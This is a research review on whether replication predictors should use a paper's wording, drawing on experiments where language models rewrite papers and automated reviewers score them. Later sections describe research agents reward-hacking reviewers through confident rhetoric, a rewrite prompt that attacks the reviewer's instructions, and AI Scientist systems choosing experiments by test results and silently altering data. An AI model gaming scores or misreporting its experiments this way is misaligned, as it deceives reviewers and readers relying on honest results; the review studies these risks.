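A score based on wording could even improve research. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the rule rewards only a feature that doesn't cause the outcome, yet people improve because changing that feature is easier when they also change something that does cause it. Suppose a predictor rewards exact descriptions of procedures. A researcher who has to write "all participants completed both tasks" may find it easier to run a study in which that is true. In Miller and colleagues' formula, the improvement equals −C₁₂, where C₁₂ is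 negative if making the two changes together saves effort. If a language model can supply the exact wording as easily for a careless study as for a careful one, C₁₂ and the improvement are both zero.

Gaming may also reveal which features matter. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a scorer who doesn't know this in advance and learns it by observing outcomes after people change their features. For replication, that means paying for new studies. This would be of little use for wording, since rewriting a finished paper can't affect what another team will find. It would be more useful for something like sample size, where a scorer might not know how much the replication rate would rise if authors recruited more participants to get a better score.

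## Experiments that change the wording and keep the results

The worked example relied on an assumption about how far authors could shift the wording part of a score. To measure this, researchers would take papers whose claims other teams have already tried to replicate, have a language model rewrite each paper without changing the results, and run a replication predictor on both versions. Any change in score would come from the wording, and researchers could compare both sets of scores with the known outcomes to see how much accuracy the predictor had lost.

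Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes a paper's wording and keeps its results. The closest is the predictor in *Interpretable Research Replication Prediction via Variational Contextual Consistency Sentence Masking* (2022), which masks some of a paper's sentences to find the ones that matter for the prediction. Masking a sentence hides both its content and its style, so this method can't separate their effects. The article's case for using text is that questionable practices leave traces in it, such as the reported p-values and the description of the procedure. Most of those traces are evidence rather than wording.

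The available evidence is therefore indirect. Some experiments measure how language models change the certainty of scientific claims. Others give the same paper in different words to automated reviewers, which are language models that rate a paper's quality. These reviewers turn prose into a score, but the score isn't a probability of replication, and the reviewers weren't trained on replication outcomes.

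### What happens to certainty in a rewrite

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave five language models 397 single-sentence scientific findings and asked them to paraphrase each finding or rewrite it in the style of The New York Times. Another model then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. Its judgements agreed with the consensus of 129 human annotators better than the average annotator's did (a rank correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34).

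Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings, depending on the model. When the models rewrote findings as news, they changed the certainty in 44% to 75% of cases, compared with 24% for news texts that people had written about the same findings. Three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two raised and lowered it about equally often. Nearly all of the change came in the first of five rounds of paraphrasing.

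In 500 whole abstracts, the models changed the certainty of a smaller share of claims, 15% to 25%, but increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues call this initial evidence because they haven't checked their whole-document method against human judgement. They also asked the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. With all three instructions, paraphrases still changed the certainty 40.1% of the time on average, down from 50.6%, although increases and decreases became about equally common. An author who asks for a faithful rewrite may still get a more or less certain claim, and can't predict which. Such changes wouldn't raise or lower a predictor's scores overall, but they would obscure whatever the original wording indicated.

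Summaries also change the breadth of claims. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the 200 abstracts and 100 full articles they came from. A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense, or recommended an action. The odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. In the summaries of full medical articles, the odds were almost five times as high as in experts' summaries of the same articles (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7). Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds, though not for Claude.

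Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The fairest comparison uses the 100 medical abstracts that every model summarized with the same simple prompt. Twenty percent of the original abstracts contained a broad conclusion.

| Model family | Older models | Models tested in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34%, GPT-4 Turbo 50% | ChatGPT-4o 65%, ChatGPT-4.5 41% |
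| LLaMA | LLaMA 2 51% | LLaMA 3.3 89% |
| Claude | Claude 2 19% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40% |
| DeepSeek | n/a | 46% |

The share rose within the LLaMA and Claude families, but the GPT results are mixed. Some of the differences may also come from randomness settings. Broad conclusions were more common when randomness was higher, and the researchers used most of the newer models through a chat website that doesn't show how much randomness it adds. All of these models are now old. Belem and colleagues tested larger and smaller versions of more recent models and found no consistent improvement with size.

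Peters and Chin-Yee found that the most common change was from a quantified statement to an unquantified one. Quantifiers are among the words associated with successful replication, so an ordinary summary that drops some of them could change a replication predictor's score without anyone intending it.

Newer GPT models can add unsupported qualifications when they revise a paper. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers to hold up under peer review. They counted ungrounded qualifications, which are sentences that limit or question a claim without support in the paragraph the model received. Among paragraphs that analyse results, the originals had 0.04 of these per 100 words. Revisions by models up to GPT-5.2 stayed close to that rate, but those by GPT-5.5 had 0.47 and those by GPT-6-astra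 had 1.30. GPT-6-astra also weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted 8%.

When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the models added such qualifications. The amount of caution in a rewritten paper may therefore depend mostly on what the author asked for, and less on the result or the model.

Their study also shows how hard it is to keep the content fixed. Two PhD students checked how GPT-6-astra had handled 58 claims, most of which it appeared to have retracted, against the full papers. Both found that the rewrite had changed 48 of the claims, and they agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. A replication team can still test the same claim after a hedge is added, but a retraction may leave the team with a different claim or none. A test of a replication predictor would have to exclude such rewrites or count them separately.

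### Automated reviewers and confident prose

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment on scores. It used 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once in a more confident style and once in a more cautious one, under instructions to leave every claim, number and citation unchanged. Six other language models then reviewed the versions one at a time and rated each from 1 to 10.

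The table shows the average ratings, how often one version got a higher rating than the other, and how often only one version scored above 4.5, which the researchers treated as acceptance.

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Cautious | Confident rated higher / lower | Only confident / only cautious accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 20% / 8% | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 40% / 6% | 21.0% / 2.8% |
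| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 36% / 27% | 15.1% / 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 52% / 9% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 36% / 10% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 55% / 19% | 19.6% / 7.9% |

All six reviewers favoured the confident versions overall, and chance is an unlikely explanation for any of their preferences. Every reviewer gave these versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, even though the evidence was the same. Ratings of the same text vary between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for most of the reviewers and 1.24 for Gemini, which explains why Gemini so often preferred the cautious version.

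As a control, Claude Opus 5 also rewrote the papers in English more typical of native or of non-native speakers, without adding errors. This made no significant difference to any reviewer's overall ratings, so rewriting alone doesn't produce the effect.

The shift in Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings can be put on the same scale as the worked example. The confident style moved a net 18% of papers over the threshold. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation across papers of about 0.9 points, so the 0.41-point gap between the two versions is nearly half a standard deviation. Sonnet's ratings of the originals separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.71. The AUC would have been just under 0.6 if every rejected paper had been in the confident style and every accepted paper in the cautious style.

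That is a rough calculation for an extreme case. The preference for confidence was similar in accepted and rejected papers, so if all authors rewrote their papers the same way, most of the shift would cancel out in the ranking.

Authors also start from their own prose rather than the cautious version, and the confident version differed much less from the originals. It scored significantly higher than the original with GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, but significantly lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini. One reason for the lower scores may be that the rewriting also removed all mentions of appendices, which could make a paper look less thorough. Gemini also rated the native and non-native versions about half a point below the originals, so its lower ratings probably have little to do with confidence.

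Another reason may be that these papers contained few hedges to remove. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. The originals' rate was low compared with machine learning papers from before language models, because hedging words in the field's abstracts had since become 22.8% rarer, according to *SciZoom* (2026). Hyland found 14.6 across eight disciplines, close to the rate in the cautious versions, though he counted differently. Fields that hedge more may gain more from a confident rewrite.

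Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran several automatic checks on the content of the rewrites. Between 72% and 80% of sentences were identical to the original. On a measure of factual consistency where 1 is perfect, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. The score for the cautious versions rose to 0.935 when the researchers ignored hedges and boosters, so part of the apparent loss of content was just hedging.

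They also compared the TF-IDF weights of the words in each version. On a scale where 1 means identical, the confident versions scored 0.998 and the cautious ones 0.993. The text model by Wu and colleagues also used TF-IDF, so a replication predictor of that kind might hardly respond to a rewrite that lowers a paper's score by almost half a point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could still respond if one of its decision trees had a cutoff on a particular hedge. A predictor that counted words with LIWC would register a large increase in tentative words, but Herzenstein and colleagues found no link between those words and replication, so a well-trained model should give them little weight. The results for automated reviewers therefore apply most directly to replication predictors that are themselves language models.

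An older experiment supports the same point in a simpler setting, where the right answers are known. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a test set that includes 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o inserted phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" into the answers, and people checked that this didn't change whether each answer was correct. Five language models were then given the correct solutions and graded the answers.

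GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers that GPT-4 had written, but only 73.7% after GPT-4 added expressions of uncertainty to them. A small Llama model's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo's hardly changed. Human judges were right 87.3% of the time without the added phrases and 87.0% with them. Larger models were generally less affected. All five models tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about current models, but the 2026 results for ICLR papers show that the problem persists.

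A model can agree with human experts and still be sensitive to wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording in the ICLR experiment, yet it also came closer to the average human rating than individual human reviewers did. A replication predictor could also do well on old papers and still be influenced by wording.

An ideal reviewer would ignore changes of style and notice changes that damage the argument. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tests both kinds of edit. Some turn active sentences into passive ones or American spelling into British, while others break the link between a paper's findings and its conclusions. The automated reviewers did badly at detecting the second kind. A reviewer that misses broken reasoning but responds to confident phrasing would not reliably predict whether a result will replicate.

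### When caution raises the score

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also changed hedges and boosters separately for three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three reviewers' ratings. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, 39% of papers scored lower and 6% higher. Removing boosters affected only Sonnet's ratings. Adding boosters to the cautious versions also lowered ratings, perhaps because a program inserted them by rule and sentences that are both emphatic and hesitant read oddly.

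Liao and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. Two language models reviewed single paragraphs and scored them out of 10. Versions that a model had revised to answer a reviewer's likely concerns scored 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than versions it had only polished. When another model deleted only the ungrounded qualifications from the revised versions, the overall rating fell by an average of 0.82 points and the soundness rating by 1.12.

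The two results may be compatible because the researchers changed different things. Scattering "may" and "appears to" through a paper makes it sound less sure without giving a reason. A qualification such as "these comparisons do not isolate the effect of length" identifies a specific gap, and a reviewer can take it as a sign of rigour even when careful readers would have worked it out anyway. The PhD students agreed that 36 of the 60 added qualifications they checked were redundant for such readers.

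The instructions also differed. Liao and colleagues told their reviewers to assume the numbers were correct and judge whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, an instruction that favours narrower claims. Deleting the qualifications also shortened the text, and ratings fell three times as far when it removed more than 23% of the words as when it removed less than 15%. Some of the drop may therefore reflect lost content. Nobody has tried both kinds of change on the same papers with the same reviewers.

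If both findings hold up, a scorer can't correct for rewriting with one fixed adjustment for caution, because one kind of caution lowers a rating and another raises it. Human readers may also rate the wording differently than the reviewers did. Four PhD students who read GPT-6-astra's versions found the qualified paragraphs harder to read, and rated the authors' certainty at 3.4 out of 5, versus 4.4 for the polished ones.

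### What a rewrite leaves behind

If a paper's wording reflects its authors' private doubts, rewriting might erase or only weaken that information. Studies of other traces people leave in their prose give some idea of what to expect.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tests how well a program can infer people's personality traits from their writing before and after a language model rewrites it. The program's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both false alarms and misses, fell from 0.647 to 0.593 for conscientiousness, where guessing would get 0.511. It fell from 0.618 to 0.556 for neuroticism and from 0.673 to 0.615 for openness. Across the three traits, the program kept about 47% to 63% of its original advantage over guessing.

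Rewriting also makes an author's native language harder to identify. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested this on research abstracts, and accuracy fell for every classifier, rewriting model and period. After GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, one classifier recognized as few as 11% of the older ones by British authors. It also missed more of the abstracts by Chinese authors than it had before the rewrite, but it was right more often when it labeled an abstract as Chinese, which suggests that their most distinctive writing habits survived.

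Both kinds of trace appear in everything a person writes, whereas doubt about one result might show in only a few sentences. A rewrite could therefore remove the signs of doubt more completely. The signs could also survive if the doubt affects which facts the author mentions and not just how the sentences sound. Testing this would again require papers with known replication outcomes.

### The price of a rewrite

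*Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* (2023) reports a test of a prototype that displayed an estimated replicability score beside each paper. One concern raised was that authors might try to raise their scores without improving the research. How likely this is depends partly on how much effort it takes.

Providers charge for language models by the token, which averages about three quarters of an English word, so a paper of about 10,000 words is roughly 13,000 tokens. In September 2026, the list price of Claude Opus 5.5 was $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output. At those prices, reading the paper costs about $0.05 and writing a new version of the same length costs $0.26, or $0.31 in total. If the model also produced 13,000 tokens of reasoning before it wrote, the total would be $0.57. Authors can also do this without a paid service. In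 the test of faulty reasoning, a fairly small open model restyled 20% to 40% of each paper's paragraphs in about three minutes on two graphics cards.

Payments to participants give a rough minimum cost for replications that recruit new people. The median replication in SCORE had 545 participants. At an assumed $2 each, that comes to $1,090, or about 3,500 times the price of the rewrite, excluding pay for planning the study, running it and analysing the data. At the same rate, increasing an original study from 40 participants to 400 would add $720. Actual costs vary widely with the kind of study, but even if participants cost a tenth as much, either option would still cost more than 100 times as much as the rewrite.

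### Which features are easiest to rewrite

Almost any change of wording costs the same, so the features below are ordered by how much someone has to know to change them honestly. The order is a judgement based on what each change requires, and no experiment has measured it.

| Feature | What an honest change requires | How rewritable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, boosters, pronouns, positive words and tone | The text alone | Very |
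| Story structure and level of detail | The whole paper, and sometimes the authors' notes | Partly |
| Details known only from doing the work | Having done the work, or a record of it | Hardly at all |

Word categories and tone come first because a model can change them one sentence at a time. In the ICLR experiment, Claude Opus 5 edited each section without seeing the rest of the paper. It still raised the rate of hedges ninefold, while leaving 72% of the sentences unchanged. Models also change certainty, tense and quantifiers without being asked.

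Story structure is harder to change, since a model has to rearrange material across paragraphs and keep the argument intact. None of these experiments tested this, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues explicitly kept the paragraphs in place. Authors also have limited freedom to restructure, because most journals expect methods before results. A model can easily remove detail, but adding it is harder because the model can only use what the paper or the authors' notes contain, for example by moving a number from a table into the text.

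Researchers learn some details only by running the study, such as why three participants dropped out or what went wrong in the pilot. A language model could invent such details for the same 31 cents, but that would be fabrication.

Liao and colleagues have some evidence that authors put knowledge of this kind into their prose. They also had models write paragraphs from a sheet that listed a paper's methods and every reported result, and compared these with the authors' paragraphs. In discussion sections, the authors made 0.38 qualifications per 100 words that had no basis in the sheet. The researchers think this is because the authors knew more than the sheet contained. Eleven of the 12 models made between 0.00 and 0.22. GPT-6-astra made 0.98, but it had received only the sheet, so its extra caution couldn't have come from experience of the study. A program that measured candor by counting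 qualifications would still rate it the most candid writer.

The same difficulty affects LIWC's certainty words. The program's total counts "clearly", which anyone can add, together with the "all" in "all participants completed both tasks", which a writer can honestly add only after checking that they did.

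## Writing as a signal of quality since language models spread

In the rewriting experiments, researchers chose which papers a language model would revise and how. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, authors have made those choices themselves, and several studies have tested whether writing features that used to accompany good work still do. The study closest to replication prediction examines how the complexity of a manuscript's prose is related to whether the manuscript gets published.

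### Complex prose and publication

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They collected 1.2 million from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

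They had no record of which authors had used a model, so they inferred it from the abstracts. They asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT and counted how often each word appeared in the original and the rewritten sentences. Suppose "intricate" appeared in one original sentence in 1,000 and one rewritten sentence in 50. Finding the word in a later abstract would then be weak evidence that a model was involved. They combined the evidence from many words to estimate what share of an abstract's sentences a model had modified, and counted a paper as assisted if that share was above 10%.

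They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, reversed so that harder text scores higher:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835.

Adding 10 words per sentence or 12 syllables per 100 words raises the score by about 10 points. The outcome was whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024.

More complex abstracts went with higher odds of publication among unassisted papers but lower odds among assisted papers. The table shows how those odds change when complexity rises by 10 points. The percentages are new calculations from the study's rounded coefficients, so they are approximate.

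| Source | Preprints since 2023 | Unassisted | Assisted | Unassisted, adjusted for field and month | Assisted, adjusted for field and month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 177,880 | +4% | −9% | +2% | −2% |
| bioRxiv | 58,958 | +2% | −4% | +2% | −2% |
| SSRN | 31,959 | +8% | −5% | +6% | −3% |

The pattern is consistent but small. A 2% rise in the odds would move a preprint's chance of publication from 50% to 50.5%. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' ratings of 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference. On a scale from 1 to 10, 10 more points of complexity went with a rating about 0.05 higher for unassisted papers and 0.03 lower for assisted ones.

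Kusumegi and colleagues write that the positive correlation "not only disappears, it inverts". The evidence for the disappearance is stronger than the evidence for the inversion. After adjustment for field and month, the difference between assisted and unassisted papers is statistically significant on all three servers. But judging by the rounded standard errors, the negative slope for assisted papers on bioRxiv and SSRN could easily be zero.

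Like complexity, promotional words were associated with publication in unassisted papers and with rejection in assisted ones. They were also 36% to 69% more common in assisted abstracts. On arXiv, for example, they made up 1.64% of the words in assisted abstracts and 0.97% in unassisted ones.

### Detection errors and self-selection

These comparisons are partly circular because the detector is based on vocabulary. If GPT-3.5 tends to use long, enthusiastic words, flagged abstracts will contain more of them almost by definition. Among flagged papers, complexity may also indicate how much of the abstract the model wrote, in which case the reversal would mean that heavily assisted papers fare worse than lightly assisted ones. The reversal was much weaker for sentence length than for syllables per word, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

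It's also unclear how many papers the method misclassifies, because nobody knows which authors used a model. Its estimates correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, but only at 0.15 to 0.30 with those of a third method. Estimates from a paper's abstract correlated with those from its introduction at 0.59 on arXiv and 0.45 on bioRxiv. These correlations measure agreement between estimates, not accuracy. The researchers expect that they missed authors who heavily edited a model's draft.

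Even a fairly good detector of language model assistance can flag many papers wrongly when most papers are unassisted. Suppose 15% of abstracts are assisted, and the detector catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 29% of the flagged abstracts would then be unassisted. If such errors were random, the measured difference between flagged and unflagged papers would be smaller than the true difference between assisted and unassisted ones. Errors that depend on vocabulary could instead create a difference where none exists.

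Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for words whose frequency rose suddenly after ChatGPT appeared, rather than classifying individual papers. They estimated from the excess that authors used models on at least 13.5% of PubMed abstracts in 2024. Earlier surges had involved nouns related to a topic, but the new excess words were mostly verbs and adjectives that affect style. The method can show that wording changed across a literature, but not whether assisted papers were worse.

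Authors also choose whether to use a model, and those who use one may differ in other ways. According to Kusumegi and colleagues, authors who started using one then posted 36% more preprints on arXiv than comparable non-users, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. An author who posts more papers may spend less time on each. Both groups in the publication analysis date from 2023 or later, so it compares different authors in the same period rather than following one group through the change.

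Publication is also a debatable measure of quality, because reviewers who recognise and dislike machine-written prose might reject more of the papers that use it, even if the research is equally good. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", but such a bias among reviewers could also explain their data.

### Job applications

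Job applications allow a better test, because an employer who hires someone based on a letter later finds out how well that person does the job. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a short written proposal and a price. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers.

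They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely it was tailored to the job. The criteria included whether the applicant had read the details of the post and understood the task. Proposals that an applicant had copied almost unchanged from another application got no marks for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers valued tailoring in particular. The part of the score that covered general qualities, such as clear English and a professional tone, had no significant effect on hiring.

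Tailoring was informative because it took effort, although usually less than two minutes. Workers tailored their proposals better when they spent longer on them, and those who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Among hired workers, those whose proposals scored one point higher were about 1.7 percentage points more likely to finish with five stars.

In April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. The researchers identified its users from the platform's records instead of guessing from the text, but they couldn't see who used ChatGPT elsewhere. The table compares applications from before ChatGPT's release with those for jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

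| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Value of one standard deviation to employers | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in chance of a five-star finish per point | +1.7 percentage points | 0.0 percentage points |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to +0.5, so the earlier association of 1.7 had almost certainly weakened. The time workers spent on an application still predicted a five-star finish nearly as well as before. But proposals no longer reliably indicated that time, and those written with the tool scored lower on average when they took longer.

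The proposals' scores varied more than before, so someone who looked only at the text might have thought that applicants had become easier to tell apart. Galdin and Silbert could see that the scores had become less informative only by comparing them with completed jobs. A replication predictor's scores could likewise stay just as spread out after they stopped predicting replication. This would take longer to notice, because replications take far longer than small coding jobs.

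Employers still paid something for tailoring in 2024, although tailoring no longer predicted a good result. They may have been slow to adjust, or they may have valued something that star ratings don't measure.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market as one in which more able workers need less effort to tailor a letter, as in Spence's account of signalling. They then simulated the same market without the written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so without a letter to set them apart they lost jobs to cheaper applicants.

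These percentages come from a simulation in which writing carries no information, and nobody has observed such a change in hiring. The model's estimates of ability are based on workers' prices and the effort they put into applying, so the percentages also depend on its assumptions about why workers behave this way.

Other studies of job applications also find that models help weaker writers most, but their results differ on whether this help leads to more callbacks or interviews. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to the Freelancer.com tool made letters more tailored and brought applicants more callbacks. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that weaker applicants' letters improved without bringing more interviews, because the gains were mostly in standard passages that recruiters care less about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using models,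 they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

Models could even make writing a better signal of skill. Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview with the economist Bo Cowgill, describes conditions in which generative AI hides differences in skill and others in which it makes them clearer. The differences could become clearer if skilled people got much more out of the same tool than less skilled people did.

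### Hedging, hype and certainty across fields

Some studies have counted hedges across whole fields, though the studies of publication and hiring didn't measure them. Hedges became rarer in machine learning abstracts, but *SciZoom* found that assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed at about 9.3 per 1,000 words.

Other fields have moved differently. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) tested whether trends in abstracts changed when ChatGPT appeared. Hedging fell in AI, statistics and quantitative biology, but rose on medRxiv, a server for medical preprints. Growth in certainty words sped up in statistics and on medRxiv, with no clear change in the other two fields. Hedging and certainty words can increase together in medical abstracts because many certainty words are just exact descriptions, such as "all" and "completed".

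Scientific writing was already changing before language models spread, so it is hard to know how much of this is due to them. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* describes earlier research that found hedges became rarer in the journal *Science* over 25 years. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites a study that found hype grew in 2.4 million biomedical abstracts between 1985 and 2020.

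Language models may have sped up some of these trends. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), sensational language in abstracts at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rose from 1.10 to 1.69 words per 100 between 2015 and 2024. The gap between machine learning and other fields widened faster after 2022. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) found that a decline in hedging was concentrated in abstracts that a model had probably influenced. The smaller decline in the other abstracts could be due to undetected model use or to the older trend.

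A change in the mix of papers can also look like a change in style. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found large differences between fields in the use of hedges and boosters. If a preprint server receives a larger share of its papers from a field where authors hedge little, its average rate of hedging will fall even if every author writes as before.

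The wording of full papers has changed as well as that of abstracts. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found "underscore" in about 20% of the 2024 papers in PMC, an archive of biomedical articles. Of the papers containing "delve", 59.3% also contained "underscore", compared with 1.3% in 2022. A predictor trained on older papers would have had few examples containing both words, so its predictions for such papers would have little basis.

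The growth of promotional language may affect a predictor based on wording more than the decline in hedging does. Herzenstein and colleagues found no link between tentative words and replication, but papers with more positive words were less likely to replicate. A predictor that learned this pattern might give lower scores to papers written with a language model's help just because the model added praise, although the lists of promotional and positive words only partly overlap.

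### Replication outcomes

None of these studies measures replication. Publication is a poor proxy for it, since SCORE's replications of published papers succeeded only 49% of the time.

None of the comparisons above includes replication rates for papers written with and without a language model's help, though teams may have repeated individual studies whose authors used one. The models that predict replication were also trained mostly on papers published before ChatGPT's release.

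Such a comparison would need many new replications. If 50% of unassisted papers replicated and 40% of assisted ones did, researchers would need about 385 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take 770 replications, whereas SCORE completed replications of 164 papers. Authors would also have to disclose honestly whether they had used a model. Otherwise, researchers would again have to guess from the vocabulary.

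## Whether to exclude wording when scoring AI-written claims

Anyone scoring AI-written claims now has to decide whether to include the wording in the predictor's input, but doesn't know whether these claims replicate as often as claims people write without AI.

### The argument for leaving it out

The argument has four premises, which differ in how much evidence supports them.

| Premise | Support | Measured or inferred |
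|---|---|---|
| Wording adds little accuracy | All text features together raised the AUC by about 0.03 | Measured, mainly in one set of 299 studies |
| The link between wording and replication runs through a human author | The likely explanations for the link, such as private doubt | Inferred |
| A research agent can change wording for cents | Model prices and rewriting experiments | Measured for the price, inferred for the effect on a replication predictor |
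| A score used as a reward gives the agent a reason to change it | Theory, and results with automated reviewers | Inferred |

If all four are true, using wording makes a predictor slightly more accurate at first, but may reduce its accuracy by much more once agents learn to word their claims to score well. Crockett and colleagues have already warned that people could game text models.

The premise about human authors is the weakest. If strong results are easier to describe, an agent's prose might be as informative as a person's. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on this premise, because a writing habit stops being informative once training rewards the habit itself.

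Experiments with automated reviewers give some idea of how much an agent could gain from rewording. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), language models rewrote 60 ICLR papers under 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer. More scores rose than fell with every reviewer. Wording didn't account for all of the increases, since one prompt told the rewriter to attack the reviewer's instructions, and some rewrites added interpretations that the results didn't support.

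Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, found a less uniform effect when they asked two models to rewrite 120 ICLR papers using six kinds of favourable framing at once. Claude Opus 4.8's versions gained an average of 0.38 points out of 10, but GPT-5.5's gained only 0.03. Neither study trained a rewriter on the scores. A research agent trained on such scores might gain more, because it would write many papers and the training would reinforce whatever raised its score.

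Li and colleagues' full experiment cost $29,166 for 4,080 rewrites and about 42,000 reviews, or roughly $7 per rewritten paper, including ten reviews. That is more than the 31 cents estimated earlier for a single pass, because their rewriters worked through each paper's source files and repaired errors. It is still far less than a typical replication would cost.

### Accuracy on honest papers

Excluding wording makes predictions slightly less accurate for authors who never tried to influence a score. The loss is probably smaller than the AUC gain of 0.03 implies, because a predictor can still use topic and method as coded entries. The model by Altmejd and colleagues predicted well without using any prose.

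The choice depends partly on how likely gaming is. In the earlier worked example, including wording raised the AUC from 0.696 to 0.725 if nobody gamed it, but lowered it to 0.593 if authors polished the wording by one standard deviation only in claims that would fail. If these were the only two possibilities, excluding wording would be better whenever the chance of such gaming was above about 22%. Milder gaming would have to be more likely to justify excluding wording.

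When a research agent is rewarded according to the score, the ranking of its claims may matter less than what the agent learns. Polishing all its claims equally would do little harm to the ranking. But in the worked example, one standard deviation of polish raises the score as much as 0.6 standard deviations of better evidence, so the agent could earn a higher reward by polishing its wording, without recruiting more participants.

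### Mixed and unknown authorship

Many papers combine human and machine writing, and a scorer often can't tell how much of each they contain. A rule that excluded wording only for AI-written papers would need a way to identify them. Current detectors often give conflicting results, and relying on authors to declare their use of a model would give them a reason to hide it.

The rule doesn't have to depend on authorship, though. A scorer could exclude wording for every paper written since ChatGPT's release and accept slightly worse predictions for papers that people wrote without AI. Authorship is also clearest where the incentive to game the score is strongest, because a developer who trains a research agent on a score knows which claims the agent wrote.

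### Selective analysis

An agent can also manipulate evidential features, either by reporting false numbers or by running analyses until one works. If there is no real effect, 20 independent analyses give about a 40% chance of at least one significant result in the predicted direction. A person might take days to run 20 analyses, but an agent can run them on existing data with very little effort.

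Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. The researchers gave each system's internal reward mechanism five candidate experiments, ranked by their results on training and validation data. In one condition, the test results followed the same order, and in the other, the researchers reversed them so that the worst-ranked candidate had the best test results.

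When the results were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst-ranked candidate in 49% of 200 trials, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%. If a system picks its experiments by their test results, the reported result will make the method look better than it is, even if the paper is plainly worded. Both systems also sometimes used only part of the supplied data or generated their own, and their papers didn't always disclose this.

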